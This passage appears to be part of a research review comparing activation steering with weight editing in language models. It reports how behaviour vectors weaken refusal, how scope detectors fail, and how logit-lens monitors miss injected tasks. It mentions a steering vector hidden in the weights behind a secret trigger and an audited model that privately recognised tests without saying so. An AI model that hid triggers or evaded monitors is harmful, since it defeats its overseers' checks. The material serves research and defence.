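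For now, a vector that points strongly away from the refusal direction deserves suspicion, but low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe. The audit itself supports this. Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector $v$ that lies along the refusal direction $r$, a vector of length 1:

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

Removing that part reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11–25%, depending on the model. If that part had caused all of the harm, removing it should have restored normal refusal.

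An invented example shows how so much of the effect can remain. Let the refusal direction be $r = (1, 0)$ and the direction the model uses to recognise harm be $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. Steering with $v = (-1, -2)$ at strength 1 lowers the harm score by 2. Removing the part of $v$ along $r$ leaves $(0, -2)$, which still lowers the score by 1.2. Li and colleagues point out that later layers could also rebuild part of the effect after the injection.

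### Removing the part that does the damage

Two of the audit's researchers then looked for a better direction to remove. In Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, the method learns a unit vector $u$ and subtracts its share from the behaviour vector:

$$v^* = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

Training adjusts $u$ to make the steered model at least as likely as the original to use typical refusal words on harmful requests. One constraint requires the output probabilities to stay close to those with the uncorrected vector on prompts that call for the steered behaviour, and another requires that the model not become more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Whenever training violates a constraint, the method automatically gives it more weight.

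The researchers corrected vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They tested harmful requests in plain wording and with six kinds of adversarial prompt, three of which the training had not included. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over behaviours and prompt types, with the worst combination in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
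|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The corrected vectors kept 105% of the original effect on behaviour in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. In Qwen 14B, they kept only about 75% when steering towards the behaviour. Refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's, but in Llama the correction raised it by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector.

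Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety is separable from the benefit of steering. Their results show that a developer can often get the benefit without the loss, but "separable" overstates how cleanly the two divide. In both Qwen models, the corrected vectors reduced harmful compliance below its level without steering, making the models more cautious.

The results also depend heavily on the constraints. When the researchers retrained Llama's corrigibility vector without the limit on false refusals, false refusals rose 13 points above the unsteered level. With neither constraint, they rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than without steering. Removing two directions instead of one from Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector improved safety slightly more but halved the steering effect. The part of a vector that harms refusal therefore seems to lie close to parts that do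 something useful, and the method needs examples of both to separate them.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding harmful requests to the examples they used to make the compliance vector. This reduced the harm and kept the benefit, but they describe the study as preliminary.

### Leaving harmless inputs unchanged

Another approach changes which inputs the vector affects. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, start from the opposite problem. A refusal vector protects a model from harmful requests, but added to every prompt it makes the model refuse almost everything. They replace the fixed vector with one computed from the hidden state:

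$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta h \approx \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for harmless prompts} \\ r & \text{for harmful prompts} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength, $r$ is the refusal vector and $\Delta$ is a matrix. To build $\Delta$, the method collects hidden states from harmless prompts and finds the directions they barely use, which together approximate the *null space* of those states. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a state that lies in those directions. The method then sets $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ and fits $\tilde\Delta$ so that harmful prompts produce $r$. When a hidden state $h$ comes from a harmless prompt, $Ph$ is close to zero, so the injected vector nearly vanishes. AlphaEdit, the factual editor mentioned earlier, protects stored knowledge in much the same way.

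The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that each model resisted, averaged over seven kinds of prompt, and a usefulness score out of 100. The score is the average of four tests: general instructions, two sets of mathematics problems, and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resisted | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% |
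| | Usefulness | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Resisted | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| | Usefulness | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Resisted | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| | Usefulness | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer provides most of the plain vector's protection while barely reducing the model's usefulness. Another conditional method in the same comparison scored 0% on both mathematics tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its scope detector misclassified the problems as harmful requests. If so, a detector can fail badly on a kind of input that was missing from the data used to set it up.

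The protection of harmless inputs is only approximate. It depends on the sample of harmless prompts and on the threshold chosen for counting a direction as unused. AlphaSteer was also inconsistent against adversarial prompts, with Llama resisting only 63% of one kind. The experiments did not include large models or models trained to reason at length.

Preserving refusal while steering with a vector that has a harmless purpose, such as the one for JSON, would require the reverse of AlphaSteer's constraint, with $\Delta h \approx 0$ on harmful requests and $\Delta h \approx v$ on prompts within the vector's scope. Sheng and colleagues did not try this. The constraint would be hardest to satisfy when a harmful request falls within that scope, for example if someone asks for harmful instructions in JSON.

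### How to test a task representation

No published study appears to have measured whether function vectors or task vectors weaken refusal. A function vector usually acts at the last token of the prompt, often at high strength, so it could disturb the first word of the reply, where a refusal begins. But refusal could also survive, because a single injection often fades after one subtask, whereas the behaviour vectors above typically act on many tokens.

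The test requires a model that already refuses harmful requests, which excludes GPT-J. A researcher would set the layer and strength using ordinary antonym prompts, then run several hundred harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones, both with and without the vector. Each harmful request should appear in both plain wording and a standard adversarial form. With 400 requests, a harmful compliance rate of 4% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

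The researcher should count refusals, harmful answers, antonyms and nonsense separately, rather than counting only refusals. An antonym vector, for example, might make the model answer a harmful request with the opposite of its last word, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

These tests also need the random and shuffled-example controls from the earlier scorecard, because Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that even random vectors can break refusal.

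The researcher should run the test once injecting at the last token only and once injecting at every new token. If the system has a scope detector, the harmful requests should include some that it lets through, such as a request to translate dangerous instructions with a translation vector. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes, which would apply here too.

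## Injection and factual editing on the same tests

Two research groups have scored injection and weight editing on the tests built for factual editing. Their injections each change a single fact, such as the city the Louvre is in, so the results don't apply directly to task representations or behaviour vectors. In these tests, injection preserves neighbouring answers about as well as ROME in one model and somewhat less well in another. Much of injection's score comes from a scope detector rather than the injection itself.

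### How SAKE moves a fact

ROME builds an edit around a single sentence. SAKE, the method of Scialanga and colleagues, uses many. To move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, it works like this:

1. A language model writes 100 paraphrases of "The Louvre is in the city of", each of which stops where the answer should come. For tests of ripple effects, it also writes sentences about the consequences of the edit.
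2. SAKE runs the model on these sentences and records the last token's hidden state after the final layer. These source states lead to "Paris".
3. It runs the sentences again after an instruction not to mention Paris and to repeat the version with Rome. The resulting target states lead to "Rome".
4. It fits a map $m$ that turns the source states into the target states.
5. If the scope detector described earlier places a new prompt close enough to the paraphrases, SAKE replaces the final state $h$ with $m(h)$. Otherwise it does nothing.

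The map comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. With $\mu_s, \mu_t$ for the means of the source and target states and $\Sigma_s, \Sigma_t$ for their covariances, which describe how the states spread out,

$$m(h) = Ah + b, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

Here $A$ is the matrix that gives the moved source states the same spread as the target states. It is the only symmetric matrix that does so without reversing any direction:

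$$A\,\Sigma_s\,A = \Sigma_t$$

If both sets of states had the same spread, $A$ would change nothing and SAKE would just add the mean difference $\mu_t - \mu_s$. In one dimension, suppose the source states have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target states have mean 6 and standard deviation 3. Then $A = 3$ and $b = 0$. A source state at 3, one standard deviation above the source mean, moves to 9, one standard deviation above the target mean. Adding the mean difference would move it to 7.

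### Locality on CounterFact and within one subject

Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with ROME and with plain vector addition, which adds the difference between hidden states from one pair of prompts. The first three scores in the table are percentages over 2,000 CounterFact edits. The last comes from 885 RippleEdits edits and covers questions about the edited subject whose answers should stay the same.

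| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Same-subject locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 39.4 |
| | Plain addition | 85.0 | 29.8 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| | SAKE | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 | 29.9 |
| | Plain addition | 90.1 | 33.7 | 81.5 | 59.4 |
| | SAKE | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 56.9 |

On GPT2-XL, the three methods score within two points of each other on locality. On Llama 2, ROME left more neighbouring answers unchanged than either form of injection. SAKE's clearest advantage is on paraphrases, and most of it comes from the matrix $A$. When the researchers kept SAKE's 100 paraphrases but added only the mean difference, success on paraphrases fell to 35% on GPT2-XL and 41% on Llama 2.

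Injection does better on same-subject locality, probably because of what triggers each method. ROME's key depends on the subject's name, so the edit applies in full to any question about the Louvre. Injection's detector uses the whole prompt, so it can distinguish a question about the museum's opening date from one about its location.

Scialanga and colleagues ran plain addition with SAKE's scope detector, because its locality scores would have meant little without one, so neither locality figure describes a vector that is always on. They give no figures for the vector alone.

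### MEGA and a second set of scores

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an edit succeeds. They measured how much each layer's attention and perceptron outputs raised or lowered the log-probabilities of the new and old answers. They tested ROME, MEMIT, further training, and an editor that puts the new fact in the prompt. With all four, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and perceptrons together suppressed the old one.

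The paper's own method, MEGA, therefore steers attention outputs over a range of layers, such as 13 to 31 in Llama 2. At each layer it compresses the states to 512 numbers, fits a map like SAKE's, and adjusts the attention output so that the residual stream matches the mapped state. It also uses the same kind of scope detector. Steering the perceptrons over the same layers made the edit in only 3% of cases on GPT2-XL and in none on Llama 2.

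On CounterFact, MEGA reached 99% efficacy in both models, with 93% generalization on GPT2-XL and 91% on Llama 2. The next table compares the Llama 2 scores from the two papers.

| Method | Efficacy, SAKE paper | Efficacy, MEGA paper | Locality, SAKE paper | Locality, MEGA paper | Same subject, SAKE paper | Same subject, MEGA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 100 | 93.5 | 91 | 29.9 | 53 |
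| MEMIT | 74.4 | 100 | 74.4 | 94 | 24.5 | 41 |
| SAKE | 97.7 | 98 | 85.6 | 84 | 56.9 | 48 |
| MEGA | – | 99 | – | 89 | – | 33 |

MEMIT's scores differ so much because Scialanga and colleagues wrote all the edits into one model at once, while Cao and colleagues made 120 edits one at a time and reset the model after each. ROME and SAKE have similar CounterFact scores in both papers. The SAKE paper's low scores for MEMIT are therefore evidence about large batches and shouldn't count against weight editing in a comparison of single edits. In the MEGA paper's test of single edits on Llama 2, both weight editors preserved more neighbouring answers than both injection methods, although a gap of two or three points means little with 120 edits.

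The same-subject scores are harder to reconcile. On GPT2-XL, SAKE beats ROME in both papers. On Llama 2, the order reverses, and MEGA does far worse than ROME. Cao and colleagues selected their 120 RippleEdits edits to include enough two-step questions, so the two papers used different mixes, but that may not explain the whole change. SAKE also made the main edit only 47% of the time in their RippleEdits test. Injection's advantage on other facts about the same subject is therefore not established.

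A software setting could also distort such comparisons. Both papers ran ROME and MEMIT through the EasyEdit library. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) found that one EasyEdit setting restores the original weights before the editing function returns, so a test run afterwards scores the unedited model. Cao and colleagues used this setting. ROME's efficacy of 100% shows that they measured efficacy on the edited model, but the other scores are worth checking.

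### How much of the locality belongs to the detector

Suppose a detector fires on a share $r$ of paraphrases and, by mistake, on a share $q$ of prompts outside the scope. Let $e$ be how often the intervention produces the new answer when it is on, and $c$ how often it changes an answer it should have left alone. If an unsteered model never gives the new answer,

$$\text{generalization} = r\,e, \qquad \text{locality} = 1 - q\,c$$

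A vector that is always on has $q = 1$, so its locality is only $1 - c$. The detector determines $r$ and $q$, and the vector or map determines $e$ and $c$.

Cao and colleagues' results on variants of MEGA allow an estimate of $q$. On GPT2-XL, variants too weak to make the edit left nearly 100% of neighbouring answers unchanged, while many of the successful ones left exactly 87.1% unchanged, whichever layers they steered. Most likely, the detector fired on 12.9% of neighbouring prompts and those variants changed the answer on all of them. On Llama 2, locality was 88.8% for all eight variants, including two that made the edit less than 1% of the time, so the steering can hardly have determined that score.

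Changing the distance threshold moves $r$ and $q$ together, as Scialanga and colleagues confirmed on 150 edits. This invented example uses $e = 0.95$ and $c = 0.9$:

| Threshold | Fires on paraphrases | Fires on neighbours | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 4% | 67% | 96% |
| Medium | 88% | 13% | 84% | 88% |
| Loose | 95% | 30% | 90% | 73% |

All three rows use the same map, yet locality varies by 23 points. Small differences between papers may also come from the detector. The published threshold for CounterFact is 6.75 for SAKE and 6.5 for MEGA, so MEGA's higher locality could partly reflect a stricter detector.

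Plain addition and SAKE used the same detector on Llama 2, yet SAKE's locality was four points higher, so the detector doesn't fully explain locality. If they also used the same threshold, the detector must have fired on at least 18.5% of neighbouring prompts, and SAKE's map did less damage on those prompts than the plain vector did.

A detector could also be used with weight editing, to choose between the original weights and an edited copy. WISE does something similar by storing edits in a separate memory and choosing for each input whether to use it. In Singh's tests on GPT-J, WISE kept 99.9% of neighbouring answers in CounterFact, compared with 69.9% for ROME. A fair comparison between injection and weight editing would use the same detector with both methods or no detector with either.

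### Where detectors fail

GRACE, another editor with a detector, scored 100% on locality but 0% on efficacy in Singh's CounterFact tests on GPT-J, because its detector hardly ever fired.

A more common problem is firing on the wrong question about the right subject. WISE had near-perfect locality on CounterFact but not on RippleEdits. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers should not have changed, GPT-J was correct 7% of the time with WISE and 17% with no edit. Singh's own editor, INLAY, stores each new fact outside the model and raises the scores of the words in the stored answer. In one check, its detector fired wrongly 97% of the time. Adding a test of whether the question concerned the right relation, such as location rather than opening date, reduced this to 67%.

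Many editing benchmarks can't reveal such errors because nearly all their main questions are about edited facts. Singh found that on 1,689 of these questions, a fixed rule that always used the stored edit scored exactly the same as a perfect chooser that could also leave the model alone. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half the questions, so that leaving the model alone could be right, the perfect chooser gained 4.2 points. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts do test whether a detector can stay inactive, but they always name a different subject, which makes them easier to reject than questions about the Louvre's opening date.

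Detectors for behaviour vectors have similar trouble near the edge of the scope. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected harmful requests that models had answered, then tested four ways of steering the models to refuse them. Three of the methods adjust the steering to the input. For each request, the paper added 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. Methods that blocked the harmful variants well could still cause many refusals of the harmless prompts, even when scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, hardly changed.

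The scope can also depend on the model's hidden state rather than the wording of the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered models towards saying "I don't know", which is useful only when their answer would be wrong. To limit the steering to those cases, they used a detector that reads the hidden state for signs that the model can't reach a correct answer. They required the detector to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and at least halve the number of correct answers lost to "I don't know". It passed in Qwen3.5 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B.

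Most of these detectors decide once per prompt. Others, according to *GAPS* (2026), decide again at every token. *GAPS* does this too, and also chooses which numbers in the hidden state to change. It could suit a translation vector that should stop after one word, though its tests concern behaviour.

### Persistence, removal and accumulation

A factual edit stays in the weights and is copied with them, whereas an injection lasts only while the software keeps applying it. Using injection to edit facts therefore requires storing a vector or map for each edit and running a detector on every prompt. In Llama 2 7B, SAKE's matrix $A$ has about 17 million entries. Stored in full, the matrices for 2,000 edits would hold about 34 billion numbers, five times the model's parameter count. ROME needs no extra storage because it overwrites existing weights.

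Within a conversation, though, injection can be more persistent than factual editing. Scialanga and colleagues followed 150 edits with a remark such as "Really?" and a claim that the old answer was right. Llama 2 then gave the new answer 23% of the time after a ROME edit, 98% with plain addition and 98.7% with SAKE. The injection acts after the model has read the objection, so it can push the model back to the new answer. This helps when the edit is correct, but a user may be unable to talk the model out of a mistaken one.

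Injection is easier to remove than an edit to the model's weights. Scialanga and colleagues cite evidence that making the opposite weight edit does not restore the original model and can seriously damage it. A developer can go back to a saved copy of the original weights, but this also removes every later edit. With SAKE, the developer removes an edit by deleting one map. Switching an injection off in the middle of a conversation can leave some of its effects in place, because the model's earlier output stays in the context and its stored attention states may carry traces of the vector.

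Some weight editors get much worse as edits accumulate. In Singh's tests, ROME had lost its earlier edits and its locality by the 25th successive edit, sooner than in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. MEMIT showed no such decline at the points Singh recorded. Injection doesn't change the weights, but as the number of stored edits grows, the detector has more of them to confuse. With 400 edits in INLAY's memory, locality on GPT-2 XL was 57%. It rose to 100% when Singh required the best match to beat the second-best by a clear margin. Cao and colleagues tested only single edits and call larger numbers an open challenge.

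Vectors can also interfere with each other when several are active at once. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes combining behaviours as an unsolved problem for existing steering methods, whereas researchers can already combine learned weight changes with high accuracy. Injection therefore does not always have the advantage when changes accumulate.

### Ripple effects and cross-effects

The rates reported in the two fields also can't be compared directly, because tests for ripple effects count wrong answers about linked facts, while tests for cross-effects count detectable shifts in behaviour, many of them small.

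Injection does not avoid ripple effects when used to change a fact. Scialanga and colleagues tested Llama 2 on questions that combine the edited fact with a second fact about the new answer. ROME scored 27.5%, plain addition 9.6% and SAKE 44.3%, but SAKE's map was fitted using examples of such consequences, which ROME did not use. In Cao and colleagues' test, SAKE scored only 13% on this kind of question, against 20% for ROME.

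Factual editing and injection both damage some facts or behaviours more than others. Edits do the most harm to other facts about the same subject. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with behaviour vectors and found that steering towards initiative shifted 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent shifted nine. In both fields, similarity measures only partly predict where the damage will occur.

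The table compares the damage point by point. The figures for nearby prompts and same-subject questions come from single edits in the SAKE and MEGA papers.

| Point of comparison | Factual edit in the weights | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby prompts | ROME preserves 83–93% of answers | With a detector, 81–89% |
| Same subject, other facts | 27–53% correct after ROME | 32–59% correct with a detector |
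| Tone, initiative and similar traits | Outside the scope of the editing tests | Behaviour vectors often shift them |
| General ability | Can collapse after many edits | Falls at high strength while the vector is on |
| Many changes at once | Depends heavily on the editor | Weights stay intact, but detectors and vectors can conflict |
| Removal | Difficult for one edit among many | Stop applying the vector |

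### Turning a vector into a weight change

Injection and weight editing overlap, since a vector can be used to construct a weight edit. However, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that a matrix can't reproduce the addition of a constant vector. Converting a vector into a weight change therefore also changes when it takes effect.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, make use of this. They start from behaviour vectors and edit the output weights of single attention heads and single neurons in the perceptrons. If $W$ is one of these components, $h$ its input and $v$ the behaviour vector for its layer, scaled to length 1, the edit is

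$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\, k^\top, \qquad k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v \rVert}$$

and the component's output changes by

$$\Delta W h = \frac{\lambda\,(v^\top W h)}{\lVert W^\top v \rVert}\; v$$

The factor $v^\top W h$ is what the component already contributes along $v$ on this input. The edit strengthens or weakens that contribution, so its effect is larger when the contribution is larger and zero when there is none. This roughly limits each edit to inputs where the component already contributes along $v$. For a single neuron, the effect grows with the neuron's activation, and *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes such edits as a steering vector that a condition switches on.

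The remaining choice is $\lambda$. For each component, the method computes the cosine similarity $g$ between $v$ and the component's average output. With a cutoff $t$ and a scale $s$,

$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - t,\ 0)}{s}$$

With $t = 0.2$ and $s = 0.3$, a head with $g = 0.5$ gets $\lambda = 1$, one with $g = -0.35$ gets $\lambda = -0.5$, and one with $g = 0.1$ is unchanged. When Sun and colleagues removed the cutoff $t$ and applied the edit to all components in Llama 2 7B, the model refused almost no adversarial prompts and its average score on three ability tests fell to 6%.

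With the cutoff, the method made models refuse many more adversarial prompts than steering did. The ability score is again the average of the three tests, which cover mathematics, programming and common sense.

| Model | Intervention | Adversarial prompts refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| | Vector, strength 1 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| | Vector, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
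| | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| | Vector, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

The gain came with almost no loss of ability in Qwen, but the edited Llama 2 70B lost 16 points of ability, and its mathematics score fell from 48% to 27%. The vector at strength 1 is a better choice for keeping most of Llama's ability.

Sun and colleagues also tested how often Llama 2 7B refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It refused 60% of them without intervention. With the edit, it refused 66% of them and 88% of adversarial prompts. With a vector that caused about as many false refusals, it refused only 61% of adversarial prompts.

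These results don't prove that editing weights is better than steering hidden states, because Steer2Edit also chooses which components to change, while the steering in the table acts on every layer's attention and perceptron outputs. On Llama 2 7B, steering only 2,000 selected attention units gave a refusal rate of 87.5%, close to Steer2Edit's, but an ability score of 16%, compared with 28% for Steer2Edit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the change into the weights, because each method chose its own components.

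When the factual editor AlphaEdit was adapted to change behaviour by making Llama 2 7B refuse, it raised the refusal rate on adversarial prompts from 49.9% to 50.3%. AlphaEdit edits one layer, but refusal seems to depend on many.

Conversion also loses the easy removal that makes injection attractive, and it can hide the intervention. *Scalpel and Brush* cites a method that writes a steering vector into the weights so that only a secret trigger in the prompt activates it.

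### What the comparison leaves open for tasks

Neither the SAKE paper nor the MEGA paper includes a function vector or task vector. Both use GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and Llama 2 7B, from 2023. Newer models may store facts differently, and newer weight editors would be stronger baselines than ROME.

The detector is the part least likely to carry over. Paraphrases of a fact share a subject and a relation, so they cluster around a meaningful centre. The prompts for an antonym vector could contain any of thousands of words, and "big →" may lie closer to "big in French →" than to "early →". A detector based on distance from a centre could therefore sort prompts by topic instead of by task. It would probably need training on prompts that call for an antonym and prompts that don't, including conflicting requests such as one for a synonym.

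SAKE also differs in that it acts on the final layer, where it only needs to make one known answer more likely than another. A function vector acts much earlier, and later layers must then compute a different answer for each word, so it has more chances to disturb other computations. The vector may also be too large for a weight change to imitate, since *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a match between weight and activation changes that holds only when they are small.

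A direct test would compare two ways of making the same model produce antonyms, a function vector and a small weight update trained on the same word pairs. The researcher would adjust both until they work equally well on bare word lists, then run the earlier scorecard on each, once without a detector and once with the same detector in front of both. The runs without a detector would measure the side effects of each intervention by itself, which the published comparisons do not report.

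## Judging whether injection is reliable enough for safety use

No single error rate would make injection safe for every use, because the harm from an error depends on what the vector is for. If a company relies on a vector to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, a failure gives a user instructions that the company can't take back, whereas a researcher who adds an antonym vector to see how a model responds can discard a spoiled output.

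### Three uses with different demands

People inject vectors to study a model, to adjust the style or task of a deployed model, or to prevent harm. None of these uses has an accepted standard, so the limits below are rough judgments.

| Use | Tolerable failure rate | Inputs to cover | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a model | Tens of per cent, if the effect clearly exceeds that of control vectors | The prompts in the experiment | Random and shuffled-example controls, fluency, a look at the wrong answers |
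| Adjusting style or task | A few per cent, and no more than with a written instruction | Everything users normally type, including other languages and long chats | The earlier scorecard, limits on lost ability, refusal tests |
| Preventing harm | Tiny compared with one failure per expected number of attempts | Anything an attacker might try | All of the above, attacks by outside testers, a second safeguard that fails on different inputs |

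Task representations are already good enough for much research. Function vectors worked well in many of the pairings in the 36-model test, and a researcher can choose to work with those. A developer has less choice, because a product has to work with its own model and the requests users send. Side effects also matter more in a product, where many requests have nothing to do with the vector's task.

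Averages are the wrong measure of whether injection prevents harm, because an attacker looks for the inputs on which the vector fails. The variation between inputs described earlier suggests that such inputs exist.

### How rare failures add up

Suppose a vector fails to stop a harmful request with probability $p$, and failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ requests is

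$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If injection fails on 0.1% of harmful requests and a service receives 1,000 such requests a day, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is 63%. Over a year, the expected number of failures is about 365. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 36 million.

Testing can't establish a rate that low. If a vector passes $n$ random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so confirming this target would take more than 100 million tests without a failure. Real failures also aren't independent, because anyone who finds a prompt that causes one can reuse and share it. AlphaSteer's best average in the tests described earlier was resisting 98.2% of adversarial prompts, which would let through 18 in every 1,000.

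A target this strict makes sense only for severe harms, and no single safeguard is likely to meet it. But it shows why a vector that performs very well on 400 test prompts may still be unfit to use as the only safeguard.

### Vectors that pass the checks and do something else

A success rate is also misleading if the vector doesn't perform the task its maker intended. A study posted to an online forum in August 2026 found function vectors with this fault.

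The task was to move a month forward by a fixed number, so that with a shift of three, March becomes June. The researchers extracted function vectors for all twelve shifts, from 0 to 11, in Llama 3.2 3B. They repeated this with six sets of example months, and the vectors passed three common checks:

- The model could do the task from the examples, even for months that the examples left out.
- Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
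- Injection into prompts without examples raised accuracy from 8% to 26%.

But vectors from the smaller sets of months mostly made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the shift. With a shift of five, March should become August, but these vectors would produce February or April. The researchers measured this with a margin, the share of correct answers minus the share that named a neighbouring month, over the nine shifts where the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart.

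| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy from examples, hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The average accuracy of 26% hid the problem. For shifts of 0, 1 and 11, the right answer is the same month or a neighbouring one, and vectors that worked only for those three shifts would still score 25%. The check on the model's own ability was misleading here, because with fewer months the model did better at the task while the vectors did worse. Trying 672 combinations of layer and strength did not fix the faulty vectors.

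The researchers suspect that a prompt with only three different months leaves the task ambiguous, and that the vector encodes a familiar alternative, "name the next or previous item". Ambiguity can't fully explain the result, because the model itself inferred the right rule from the same prompts. The study covers one small model and one family of tasks, so nobody knows how common such vectors are.

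Examples meant to teach one task can also fit another. The pairs "kind → unkind" and "fair → unfair" fit both "give the antonym" and "add un-". A word like "big" can separate these rules when testing the vector, but "happy" can't, because "unhappy" fits both. Researchers can check for this problem with little work by reporting how varied the examples are, identifying the most likely rival task, and counting both kinds of answer on inputs where the tasks differ.

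The goal a vector steers a model towards can depend on the vector's strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different goals, one of them negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own goal but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third goal. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show what is possible rather than what usually happens. They are still a good reason to repeat the tests after changing a vector's strength or combining two vectors that each passed alone.

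### What an overseer can see

If behavioural tests can miss a vector's real task, an overseer might hope to find it in the model's hidden states. A common tool for this is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last.

Nadaf compared the logit lens with mean-difference vectors on the 12 tasks and six models of the template test, 72 cases in total. Steering counted as a success if accuracy exceeded 10%. Decoding counted as a success if, at some layer, the right token was among the ten most likely for more than 10% of prompts.

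| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens finds no answer at any depth | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked in ten cases where the lens found nothing, though Nadaf had expected it to fail there. The most extreme case was capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy with the best template and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

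Those lens readings come from the model without the vector, so they show that injection can draw out answers the lens couldn't find beforehand. That doesn't quite answer the overseer's question, so Nadaf also applied the lens after injection. The results differed between model families. In an instruction-tuned Mistral model, readings for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama, readings for capital cities stayed below 8% at every layer, even though the steering worked.

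Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The steering score counts a right answer anywhere in the next few tokens, but the lens score doesn't. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's next-token prediction, so a low reading there suggests that the answer came later. In three of the ten cases, the task was to name a word's first letter, which a model can get "right" under the steering score just by repeating the word.

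Stronger decoders recovered some of the missing answers. A *tuned lens*, which corrects for differences in scale and offset between layers, closed only one of 14 gaps (this test counted cases slightly differently). A small neural network trained to read answers from hidden states recovered five of the ten. For first letters in an instruction-tuned Gemma model, it found the answer for 91% of words, compared with 8% for the lens and 35% for a control network trained on shuffled answers.

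Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder, but three of them concern the colours of objects. Ten guesses cover most common colours, and the control network did at least as well as the real one, so the test can't show whether the model's states contain the answer there. The two clear cases are first letters in Llama and synonyms in Mistral.

A clean reading from the logit lens does not rule out steering. Inspecting the vector itself doesn't help much either. When Nadaf converted vectors with over 90% accuracy into word probabilities, the top 50 tokens were mostly gibberish, so someone checking a working vector this way would think it was broken. Because function vectors can have very large norms, a monitor may still be able to detect an injection, without decoding any answer, by looking for hidden states far outside the normal range. Nadaf did not test this.

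More powerful tools for reading hidden states now exist. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. An obvious next step is to inject an antonym vector and check whether the description mentions opposites.

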